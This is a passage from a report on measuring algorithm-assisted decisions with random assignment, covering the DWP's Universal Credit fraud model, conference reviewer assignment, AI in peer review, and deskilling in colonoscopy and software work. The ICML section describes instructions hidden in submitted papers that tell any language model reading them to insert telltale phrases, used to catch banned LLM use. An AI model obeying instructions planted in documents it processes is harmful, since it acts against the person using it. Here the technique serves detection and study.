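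DWP accepts that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups and has promised to retrain it. It still sees only "minimal concerns" of discrimination and considers it reasonable to keep using the model. It could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions.

DWP's test of fairness is rather loose. It treats a result as good if both numbers are on the same side of 1, so the result for couples passes. But employees rejected flagged requests from couples only about a quarter as often as those from single claimants. By that measure, the model's flags were less reliable for couples than for people aged 55 to 65, a group for which DWP did see a problem.

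Groups with equal rejection rates can also bear unequal burdens. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and employees approved about the same share of flagged requests in both groups. A non-UK national was therefore more than twice as likely to wait for a review and then get the money anyway. For people aged 55 to 65, the corresponding figure is at least 2.8, because employees approved more of their flagged requests.

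IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) is more reassuring. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, saw classified material, accepted that nationality isn't a risk factor in the model, and took no further action. But a model that doesn't use nationality can still flag foreigners more often by using something related to it. DWP's figures also don't separate EU citizens from other non-UK nationals, and the two groups may differ.

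DWP could use the control group to check whether the model misses more fraud in some groups than in others. To do so, it would have to report how often employees reject low-risk requests from each group, but the assessment doesn't include those rates.

### Savings and criticism

The 7,000 rejections saved less than £5.0 million over three years, according to Schofield. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from the NAO, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives an estimate of £4.4 million. Both amounts are small compared with DWP's estimates of total fraud on advances, which fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. Schofield credits DWP's wider controls with preventing much more fraud than the model did directly, but the ranges for the two years overlap, so they don't establish that fraud fell.

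Journalists asked DWP whether the tool saved more than it cost, but DWP didn't say, according to *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026). Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told the journalists the small return raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate.

Big Brother Watch goes further, calling the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and accusing DWP of hiding the details. It wants DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. In Trendall's article, a DWP spokesperson defended the model as three times better at identifying fraud risk and added that "Real people always make the final call". Human review only partly answers the charge of bias, because it can prevent a wrongful refusal but can't spare an innocent claimant the delay, which falls more heavily on some groups. But a difference in flagging rates isn't proof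 of unfair treatment, and in the published figures the model flags people who report an illness less often than others.

The criticism of secrecy is easier to defend. DWP could publish the size of the control group and its overall rejection rate without revealing to fraudsters which features the model uses. In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year and what share were upheld. DWP's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no numbers and said that the department doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That may be accurate, since the employees who review advances decide on payments and don't conduct criminal inquiries, but the MP learned nothing about the model from it.

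The ratio of 2.9 and the group comparisons predate the promised retraining. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), sent to the Public Accounts Committee in July, concerns a later assessment of the model's effectiveness.

### Automatic approvals in Canada

Canada's immigration department also automates favourable decisions. In routine visa cases, its system approves an applicant's eligibility, which is one part of the decision, without an officer assessing it. The department says it checks whether officers would have reached the same result.

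That assurance doesn't establish whether staff choose the files at random or whether the officers know that the system has already approved them. Suppose officers recheck 1,000 approved files and agree with 990. If staff chose the files at random and mixed them unmarked with ordinary applications, this is good evidence that officers would approve about 99% of what the system approves. If the officers could see the approval, some of their agreement may be deference. If a manager picked the files, the 99% may apply only to those files.

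Even a random, blind check of approved files wouldn't show how the system influences decisions on the files it doesn't approve. Those files go to an officer, who may infer that something about them is unusual. To find out whether this affects decisions, the department could send officers some files that qualify for automatic approval, mixed in with those that don't, and leave both kinds unmarked. It would also have to keep officers from working out which are which, for instance by including some qualifying files in every officer's normal workload.

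If officers recheck a file after the approval has taken effect, the applicant loses nothing, but the officers may be able to tell that the file was approved. If they check it beforehand, the department can hide the system's result from them more easily, but the applicant has to wait.

### The burden on people picked by chance

A random check burdens people who have given no reason for suspicion. Suppose DWP reviews 1,000 low-risk requests a year out of a million. If each review adds a day, one applicant in a thousand waits a day longer for money they may need for food or rent. This is still a lighter burden than the face-to-face meeting every applicant once had to attend.

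A wrongful refusal is a more serious harm. If employees mistakenly refuse 2% of the genuine requests in the sample, about 20 people a year will lose an advance they would otherwise have received the same day. They can apply again, but some may not. An office could reduce this risk by having a second employee confirm any refusal of a control request before it takes effect. The measurement would still use the first employee's decision. To keep the second employee from guessing which requests were in the control group, the office could also send some refusals of flagged requests for confirmation.

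An office that examines only flagged cases imposes no burden of this kind, but it can't see what its model misses. Suppose organized fraudsters discover a type of request that the model rates as low risk, and soon account for 1% of all low-risk requests. Without random checks, DWP would keep paying them until the losses appeared somewhere else. Retraining might not help, because a model trained only on reviewed requests would have no examples of the new fraud, which is another instance of the selective labels problem. A random sample of 1,000 low-risk requests would contain about ten examples. A sample of 100 would contain one on average, and more than a third of samples that size would contain none.

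For advances, a small random sample seems worth the delay, provided that the delay stays near a day and the office catches most wrongful refusals. Random selection is harder to justify when the review itself is a burden on claimants. DWP also runs Targeted Case Reviews, in which people already receiving Universal Credit must send in documents to prove that their payments are right. One man told Big Brother Watch that the demands had put him under serious "psychological strain". IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that DWP is now trying out a model to choose which claims to review, and cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab in which only 21% of reviews found a payment error.

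About four in five of those people went through a review that found nothing wrong, although DWP had picked their claims as likely to contain errors. Adding people chosen by chance would probably raise that share, but without them DWP can't tell whether 21% is a good result. If reviews of random claims found errors 20% of the time, the selection would be achieving almost nothing. If they found errors 5% of the time, it would be sparing many people a pointless review. DWP could keep the burden down by first checking random claims against records it already holds, and asking claimants for documents only where those records leave a real doubt. It would then have to check a random share of claimed facts more fully to find errors that its records can't reveal.

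## Scientific conferences: assigning reviewers partly by chance

Large computer-science conferences are among the few organizations that deliberately use random assignment in their ordinary work. They publish full papers, which in computer science can count as much as journal articles. Several reviewers, usually researchers in the same field, score each paper and recommend a decision to an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers. Each reviewer therefore influences the decision but doesn't make it alone.

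These conferences receive thousands of papers at once, so software assigns the reviewers. It gives every pair of reviewer and paper a similarity score based on how closely the paper resembles the reviewer's publications, on subject areas, and on bids, which are reviewers' statements of which papers they would like to review. It then looks for the assignment with the highest total score.

Bids make the system easy to abuse. A reviewer who has made a deal with an author can bid for the author's paper and praise it, and a reviewer who dislikes a line of research can bid for papers on it and reject them. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, still warns in its handbook that a few reviewers have bid deceptively in past years. Conferences began randomizing assignments to hinder such schemes, not to measure what reviewers contribute.

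### A cap on every match

Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed a limit on how sure any reviewer can be of getting any particular paper. The organizers choose a cap, such as one half, and no pair can have a higher probability of being matched, whatever the reviewer bids. If S(r,p) is the similarity between reviewer r and paper p, and F(r,p) is the probability of matching them, the program chooses the probabilities that maximize

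expected total similarity = sum over all pairs of S(r,p) × F(r,p)

under three constraints:

- Every F(r,p) lies between zero and the cap.
- The probabilities for each paper add up to the number of reviewers it needs.
- The probabilities for each reviewer add up to no more than the number of papers that person can take.

Suppose three reviewers must each take one of three papers. The table gives invented similarity scores and, in brackets, the best assignment probabilities when none may exceed one half.

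| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 (50%) | 0.5 (0%) | 0.2 (50%) |
| Ben | 0.6 (50%) | 0.8 (50%) | 0.3 (0%) |
| Chloe | 0.1 (0%) | 0.4 (50%) | 0.7 (50%) |

Without a cap, the program would give paper 1 to Ana, paper 2 to Ben and paper 3 to Chloe, for a total similarity of 2.4. If Ana had promised the author of paper 1 a good review, she would be certain to get that paper. With the cap, she gets it only half the time, and the expected total similarity falls to 1.8.

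The program adjusts the pairs' probabilities together, because a separate coin toss for each pair might give paper 1 to both Ana and Ben and leave another paper without a reviewer. It looks for a loop of pairs whose probabilities are still between 0 and 1, which here runs from Ana to paper 1, Ben, paper 2, Chloe, paper 3 and back to Ana. Going round the loop, it raises one probability and lowers the next by the same amount, so the totals for each reviewer and paper stay the same. A coin toss decides whether the program raises Ana's chance of paper 1, Ben's of paper 2 and Chloe's of paper 3 to certainty, or lowers all three to zero, which gives paper 3 to Ana, paper 1 to Ben and paper 2 to Chloe.

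In a real conference, one loop settles only some of the matches, so the program repeats the step until all are settled. Sometimes it can change a probability more in one direction than in the other, and it adjusts the odds to compensate. If it can raise a probability by 0.2 or lower it by 0.3, it chooses the increase 60% of the time, so the average doesn't change.

### What the cap costs

The cap lowers total similarity by a quarter in the example because no reviewer there has a close substitute. A large conference has many people who could review a given paper. Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on similarity scores reconstructed from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. With three reviewers per paper and a cap of one half, the assignment kept 90.8% of the highest possible similarity. The program could also keep close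 associates off the same paper. When Jecmen and colleagues put the reviewers into random groups of 15 to stand for institutions, keeping members of the same group off the same paper did not reduce similarity further.

They also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bids for one paper and against all the others. Under the usual method, the reviewer with the eighth-best text match for a paper never got it without bidding, but always got it with dishonest bids. Even the hundredth-best match succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The cap limited the chance of success to at most 50% in every case. The cap doesn't stop reviewers from making a deal after the conference has assigned the papers, and nobody can measure how much fraud it prevents, because nobody knows who is cheating.

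OpenReview, a platform that many conferences use, has offered the method since 2021.

### Estimating what other assignment rules would have done

The cap also lets researchers estimate how a different assignment rule would have performed, because the probability of each match is known. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, did this for a workshop on privacy and for the 2022 conference of AAAI, an artificial intelligence association.

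Their method, inverse-probability weighting, counts each review more heavily if the new rule would have made that match more often than the old one:

estimate = (1 ÷ number of reviews) × sum of (result of each review × its probability under the new rule ÷ its probability under the old rule)

Suppose a conference assigns one reviewer to each of 1,000 papers and asks reviewers to rate their own expertise from 0 to 5. The organizers want to know what would happen if every paper went to the reviewer with the closest text match. Under the old rule, that reviewer had a 50% chance of being assigned the paper if it was theoretical and a 20% chance if it was applied.

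| | Papers | Reviews by the closest match | Their average expertise | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 500 | 250 | 4.0 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 |
| Applied | 500 | 100 | 3.0 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 |

All other reviews get a weight of zero, because the new rule would never have produced them. The estimate is (250 × 2 × 4.0 + 100 × 5 × 3.0) ÷ 1,000 = 3.5. A plain average of the 350 reviews would give 3.7, which is too high because theoretical papers are overrepresented among them.

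The method fails for matches that the old rule could never make. If the closest match had no chance of getting 100 of the papers, there are no reviews of that kind to weight, and collecting more data under the same rule wouldn't produce any. Suppose the estimate for the other 900 papers is still 3.5. The missing reviews could have any rating from 0 to 5, so the average for all 1,000 papers could be anywhere from 3.15 to 3.65.

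Saveski and colleagues narrow such ranges with two assumptions. The first is that if one match scores at least as well as another on every measure (text, subject and bid), its expertise won't be lower. The second is that two matches with nearly the same scores will have nearly the same expertise. The first assumption is only roughly true, as it held for a little under 80% of the observed pairs of matches that they could rank this way.

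At the workshop, which had 95 papers and 35 reviewers, the organizers gave text similarity and bids equal weight. Raising the weight on text similarity to between 75% and 90% would have increased reviewers' expertise, and this result holds without either assumption. At AAAI, where 3,145 senior reviewers handled 8,450 papers, relying mainly on subject areas instead of text similarity would have lowered reviewers' expertise.

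The cap had little effect on reviewers' expertise. At the workshop, expertise would have been about the same without it, even though the cap reduced total similarity considerably. At AAAI, a looser cap would have raised expertise slightly. Saveski and colleagues also considered a deliberately poor rule that chose the least similar reviewers among those who had some chance of getting each paper. Under the two assumptions, average expertise at AAAI would have been about 3.34 on the 0–5 scale with this rule, compared with 3.48 with the most similar reviewers.

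These results are encouraging for random routing, but they rely on reviewers' own reports of their expertise and confidence. A reviewer can feel expert and still miss a flaw in a proof. The method also assumes that a review doesn't depend on which other papers the reviewer received (no spillover), which Saveski and colleagues didn't test.

Equally expert reviewers can also reach different decisions. In 2014, NeurIPS sent some papers to two independent committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them. This experiment directly measured how much it matters who reviews a paper, but it required many extra reviews. A conference with capped random assignment could learn something similar from its ordinary reviews by applying the same weights to reviewers' scores.

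### AI feedback on reviews at ICLR

Conferences have also used random assignment to find out how AI affects reviewers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at ICLR 2025. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, read each randomly selected review along with the paper and suggested improvements. It pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It wasn't given the reviewer's scores and didn't propose new criticisms. Reviewers received the suggestions about an hour after submitting a review and could ignore them. Authors and area chairs never saw the suggestions.

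The trial randomly divided 11,553 papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. Reviewers later revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group.

That comparison slightly overstates the effect. The system sent nothing to about 3,500 of the 22,467 selected reviews, mostly because they were already well written, while the control group includes reviews of that kind. If none of those 3,500 reviewers revised their reviews, the revision rate for the whole selected group was 22.4%. If they revised as often as the control group, it was 23.9%. The feedback therefore led to about 13 to 14 more revised reviews per 100, rather than the 17 that the published rates suggest.

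Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues chose those cases from reviews that had adopted most of the suggestions. The revised reviews were also longer, and people tend to rate longer reviews more highly even when the extra text adds nothing.

The feedback had little visible effect on judgements. Reviewers' scores changed by about the same amount on average in both groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the group sizes, runs from a fall of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, so the trial can't rule out an effect that would matter to authors near the borderline.

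ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for conferences on language technology, has introduced a similar tool without randomizing who uses it. *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes improvements, as rated by the tool itself, in 120 reviews whose writers chose to use it. People who volunteer for feedback may be more willing than others to revise, so these figures don't measure how much of the improvement the tool caused.

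### Allowing or banning AI at ICML

A larger experiment took place at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two rules. One banned any use of language models in reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

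For the trial, the conference took papers whose authors accepted either rule and randomly moved 1,686 to the ban, leaving 15,191 under the permissive rule. It also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who were willing to follow either rule. As a result, 940 papers received at least one review under each rule, so Kim and colleagues could compare reviews of the same paper.

| | Ban | Permissive rule |
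|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The comparison within papers gave almost the same result, with a score difference of 0.002 points (interval −0.067 to +0.071). Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher for papers under the permissive rule, but the within-paper comparison showed no such difference.

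These are the effects of a rule that many reviewers broke. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model, and 91.5% of those under the permissive rule reported using one. The conference had also hidden instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers under the ban, for any language model given the file to insert two telltale phrases into its text. This caught only about 1.5% of their reviews.

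Kim and colleagues point out that the rule did change behaviour, so the lack of an effect can't be due to reviewers ignoring it alone. The estimated effect of using a model depends on how large that change was. If the survey is right, the rule changed whether a model was used for about 69 reviewers in 100. Dividing the interval for scores by 0.69 suggests that using a model changed a score by at most about 0.1 points on average. But a program that detects AI-written text classified 48% of the reviews under the ban as human-written and 35% of those under the permissive rule, a gap of 13 percentage points. If the true change in use was that small, the average effect on scores could be as large as half a point. The survey probably gives the better estimate, since a reviewer can use a model to understand a paper without leaving a trace in the text. But its respondents were volunteers, and most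 of them weren't in the randomized groups.

An average near zero can also hide changes in both directions, as the almost equal bail rates did in Dane County. Kim and colleagues could look for this by checking whether reviewers of the same paper agree more often when they are allowed to use a model.

NeurIPS has designed an experiment that addresses part of the problem of disobedience. Reviewers who consent will work without help on some papers and with a language model inside the reviewing website on others. NeurIPS will assign papers to the two conditions at random, and the website will record every exchange with the model. Area chairs will rate the reviews without knowing which were assisted. Reviewers can still open a private chatbot when they are supposed to work without help, and habits from assisted papers may carry over to the others, as they could have for the judge in Dane County.

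In a 2026 pilot, AAAI added complete AI-written reviews to its peer review process. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), these reviews gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. The pilot therefore couldn't show how decisions would have differed with fewer people involved.

### Specialists in an ordinary office

An office with specialists could use capped assignment much as conferences do. It would list who is qualified for each kind of case, score how well each person suits it, and let the software draw a reviewer and store the probability. The scores could come from managers rather than from bids or publications. The office would then keep part of the knowledge that was lost in Peru, where the loss meant that about 5 fewer cases in every 100 were finished on time.

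The cap also determines how many qualified people random routing requires. A case that needs one reviewer must have at least two qualified people if the cap is one half, and at least four if it is one quarter. If only one person in a tax office understands shipping companies, the office can't use random routing to measure what difference that person makes. It could instead ask an outside specialist to decide a sample of the same files independently.

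A cap on assignment probabilities is designed to prevent fraud, but an office that wants to measure its reviewers also needs a minimum probability. With only a cap, the program might give a qualified reviewer a 1% chance of getting a certain kind of case. Each such case would have a weight of up to 100, and a single odd decision could distort the estimate. If every qualified reviewer had at least a 10% chance, no weight would exceed 10. The office would lose some similarity between reviewers and cases, but it could compare all its qualified reviewers.

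Conferences can also choose the best assignment probabilities for thousands of papers at once, because the papers all arrive by one deadline. Benefit claims arrive every day, and the office can only choose among reviewers who are free. It would have to record who was available when each claim came in, since that affects each reviewer's probability of getting the claim.

The largest difference is that several people review each paper, while a benefit claim usually has one reviewer. Comparing reviewers takes far fewer cases when they decide the same ones. Suppose one reviewer refuses 20% of claims and another refuses 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an office that gives them separate claims needs about 290 per reviewer. If both independently decide the same claims and disagree on 14 in every 100, a little over 100 claims are enough. An office could have a second reviewer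 independently decide a small random sample of claims.

A poor match also does more damage when there is only one reviewer. At a conference, the other reviewers and the area chair may notice that someone has misunderstood a paper, but in a benefits office the same mistake may stop a payment. Randomization does little harm at conferences, but that may not be true in a benefits office, so an office should start with a narrow pool of well-qualified reviewers for its hardest cases.

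An office short of specialists may prefer to use them only where they help most. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on about 3,400 past ICLR papers. A language model assessed ten aspects of each paper, and human assessments replaced or supplemented the model's on a few chosen aspects. With 20–30% of the human information, the method predicted the final review scores about as well as with all of it. But Tan and colleagues could work out which aspects mattered because people had already reviewed the papers in full. An office that collected human assessments of only those aspects would still need an audit holdout to check the AI on the rest.

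## Taking the tool away after people have come to rely on it: colonoscopy, software and a proposed trial schedule

A silent run doesn't show how reviewers who have worked with a tool for years would decide if they had never had it. They may be out of practice or may have picked up the AI's habits. Either would change their decisions in the cases the office uses for comparison.

Taking a tool away after people have come to rely on it can go wrong in at least two ways. Doctors in Poland seemed to get worse at working unaided, and many software developers in a paid experiment no longer wanted to work that way.

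### Colonoscopies before and after the AI arrived

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomized trial, so the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared unaided examinations done after the system arrived with those from the three months before. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction,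 while the doctors got used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%) afterwards. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study is observational even though it was done within a randomized trial, because the trial randomized which days had AI, not which patients came before or after the tool arrived. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues still found the fall after adjusting for age and sex. But Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the centres took more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from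 795 before the tool to 1,382 after it, counting those done with and without AI. Patients from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that nobody recorded.

There are other reasons for caution. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, though that estimate is imprecise. In a commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) writes that the paper doesn't make clear whether all of the later unaided patients were randomly assigned to that group. She also notes that it doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

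*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence beyond the Polish study that doctors lose skill after using AI, and it treats that study's result as an early signal. That seems about right, because a drop of a fifth in three months is too large to ignore, but the study's design can't show that the tool caused it.

### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

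Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway over 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is quicker to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

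| Examinations finding a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first (interval 0.76 to 1.12). With a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval includes anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of more than two. In the Polish study, the same ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

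The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked unaided on one day and with AI on another, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the tool altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the tool is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have been looking less carefully out of habit, without having lost the skill.

The Norwegian trial can't settle the question, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order and none worked without AI throughout. On average, the less experienced doctors' examinations in the last phase came 17 months after those in the first. If 17 months of practice would normally have raised their detection rate by four points, and relying on AI lowered it by four, the two effects would cancel out and the trial would show no change. The same problem weakens a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which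 unaided detection rates did not fall after the tool was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may change over three years with or without AI.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

An experiment that randomly takes a tool away also needs people who are willing to work without it. In a February update, METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, reported that software developers had become less willing to do so.

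METR asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they meant to do on their own projects, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without permission to use AI. The developers recorded how long each task took. The first study ran from February to June 2025, and a second began in August with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed (confidence interval) |
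|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Second study, ten returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Second study, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The widely discussed slowdown in the first row was measured with tools from early 2025 and is now out of date. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but considers its second study only very weak evidence of how much, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it.

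Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less patient with the rules.

The following example shows what happens when developers hold such tasks back.

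| | Tasks | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 60 | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks that suit AI | 40 | 10 | 4 |

If the developers submit everything, the tasks take 1,000 hours without AI and 700 with it, so AI saves 30%. If they hold back half of the tasks that suit AI, the remaining ones take 800 hours without it and 620 with it, a saving of 22.5%. If they hold back all of them, the measured saving falls to 10%. Random assignment still divides the submitted tasks fairly, so nothing in the data looks wrong. The result is a good estimate for the tasks that developers were willing to do without AI, which are the ones where AI helps least.

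Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the finished ones would make unaided work look faster than it was. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard to tell how long the first task had taken.

METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reweighted the data to account for the missing tasks and developers, and got a speed-up of about 20%. Its author chose assumptions that favour a high figure, to see how much selection could matter, and doesn't present the result as a best guess.

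METR is now considering running shorter, better-paid experiments, giving developers tasks they can't choose, and randomly assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. The last change would stop developers from picking tasks but would make them even more reluctant to join, since any of them might have to work without AI for the whole experiment.

An office has an advantage here, because claims and permits arrive whether or not anyone wants to handle them. But employees can still leave a difficult file until a day when the tool is on, or open a private chatbot, as some ICML reviewers did despite the ban. An office can limit the effect on the results by recording every case before the draw and counting it in its assigned group, even if someone used AI on it against the rules or never finished it. A rising number of unfinished cases in the hidden group would be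 a sign that people had come to depend on the tool.

### Four effects of a tool

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate a tool's effect on the decision at hand from its effect on the person deciding. All four compare reviewers at the same point in time. Let Y(past, now) be the average result, such as the share of correct decisions. *Past* is 1 if the reviewers had the tool in every earlier case and 0 if they had it in none. *Now* is 1 if they have it in the present case and 0 if they don't.

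Suppose that, after a year, an office could observe all four combinations:

- Reviewers who have never had the tool decide 80% of cases correctly.
- Reviewers who get it for the first time decide 86% correctly.
- Reviewers who have had it all year decide 84% correctly.
- Reviewers who have had it all year and lose it today decide 74% correctly.

| Effect | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
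| Global | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 84 − 80 = +4 |
| Immediate | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 86 − 80 = +6 |
| Habituation | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 84 − 86 = −2 |
| Skilling | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 74 − 80 = −6 |

The global effect is the benefit of having the tool all year compared with never having it, and it equals the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here 6 − 2 = 4. In this office the tool helps a new user by 6 points, and long use reduces that benefit by 2. The skilling effect shows that people who have used the tool for a year do 6 points worse without it than people who never had it.

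If a tool does harm at first but people improve with use, they could practise with it on old cases before they handle real ones. If it helps at first but less with time, as here, reviewers may be accepting its advice too readily, or they may have grown tired of its mistakes and stopped reading its advice. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which, because the two problems call for different training.

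The effects also help explain a change over time. Suppose the tool improved accuracy by 8 points when it was new and improves it by 4 a year later. If people who start using it now gain 6 points, then 2 of the 4 lost points are due to habituation, and the other 2 are due to something other than long use, such as a different mix of cases or unassisted reviewers getting better with experience. Retraining staff to reverse habituation would therefore not recover all 4 points.

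### When lost skill looks like usefulness

Most offices that hide advice at random would do so among people who already use the tool. In the example, they would compare 84% accuracy on cases with advice to 74% on cases without it, and report a gain of 10 points. Only 4 of those points are the tool's benefit, and the other 6 are skill that reviewers lost by using it.

In general,

gain measured among long-time users = global effect − skilling effect

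because Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) is the same as [Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]. Here it is 4 − (−6) = 10. Random assignment doesn't help, since chance ensures only that the cases are alike, and every reviewer in the comparison has the same history. The error grows as skill declines. A tool that improved nothing could seem more valuable every year, simply because people were getting worse at working without it.

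If people learn from using a tool, the measured gain will be too small instead of too large. Suppose long-time users would decide 83% of cases correctly after losing the tool. The measured gain would be 1 point, and the office might drop a tool that had raised its accuracy by 4 points.

The figure of 10 instead measures how much worse decisions would become if the system went down tomorrow. An office should know that number, but shouldn't mistake it for the return on its investment.

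The Polish colonoscopies look like a real instance. In the months after the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% of those without. Before it arrived, they had found them in 28.4%. The assisted examinations therefore look about 3 points better than the unassisted ones from the same months, but about 3 points worse than those from before the tool arrived. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. A rough 95% interval runs from −1.5 to +7.5 points for the first and from −7.5 to +1.4 for the second.

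Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may have inflated the results of earlier randomized trials of such tools. They cite a pooled gain of 8.1 points across 20 trials. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before. That objection is fair, and it is a good reason for trials to report doctors' previous use of AI.

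METR's second study may have the same problem, because many developers had got used to AI by late 2025 and their unaided work may have been slower than it once was. That would inflate the measured speed-up, while the missing tasks would reduce it, and nobody can tell from the data which error was larger.

### The same calculation for influence

The outcome doesn't have to be accuracy. If an office compares how often decisions match the AI's recommendation, the trap works in reverse.

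Suppose agreement with the AI is 70% without its advice and 95% with it, as in the southern licensing office, but the 70% now comes from reviewers who have never had the tool. Long-time users have learned how the tool tends to decide, so they agree with its recommendation on 80% of cases even when it is hidden. If the office compares shown with hidden cases among these users, it will find a difference of 15 points instead of 25. It will count the other 10 points as the reviewers' own judgement, although they come from what the reviewers learned by using the tool.

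Randomly withholding the tool from experienced users can therefore make human influence look stronger than it is. The spillover test in Dane County was probably too weak to rule this out.

Wang and Baiocchi call a decision "yielding" if the reviewer would have disagreed with a hidden recommendation but goes along with a visible one. If no reviewer ever turns against the AI's answer because of seeing it, the average effect of yielding is

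effect per yielding decision = global effect on accuracy ÷ global effect on agreement

With the invented figures, this is 4 ÷ 25, or 0.16. For yes-or-no decisions, that means the AI was right in 58% of the cases where it changed a reviewer's mind, and the reviewer would have been right in the other 42%. Of the 25 decisions the AI changed, about 14.5 got better and 10.5 got worse, which leaves the gain of 4. The office would learn how often its reviewers give way when they shouldn't. If seeing the advice makes some reviewers decide against it, the calculation is no longer exact.

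### Staggered starts and staggered stops

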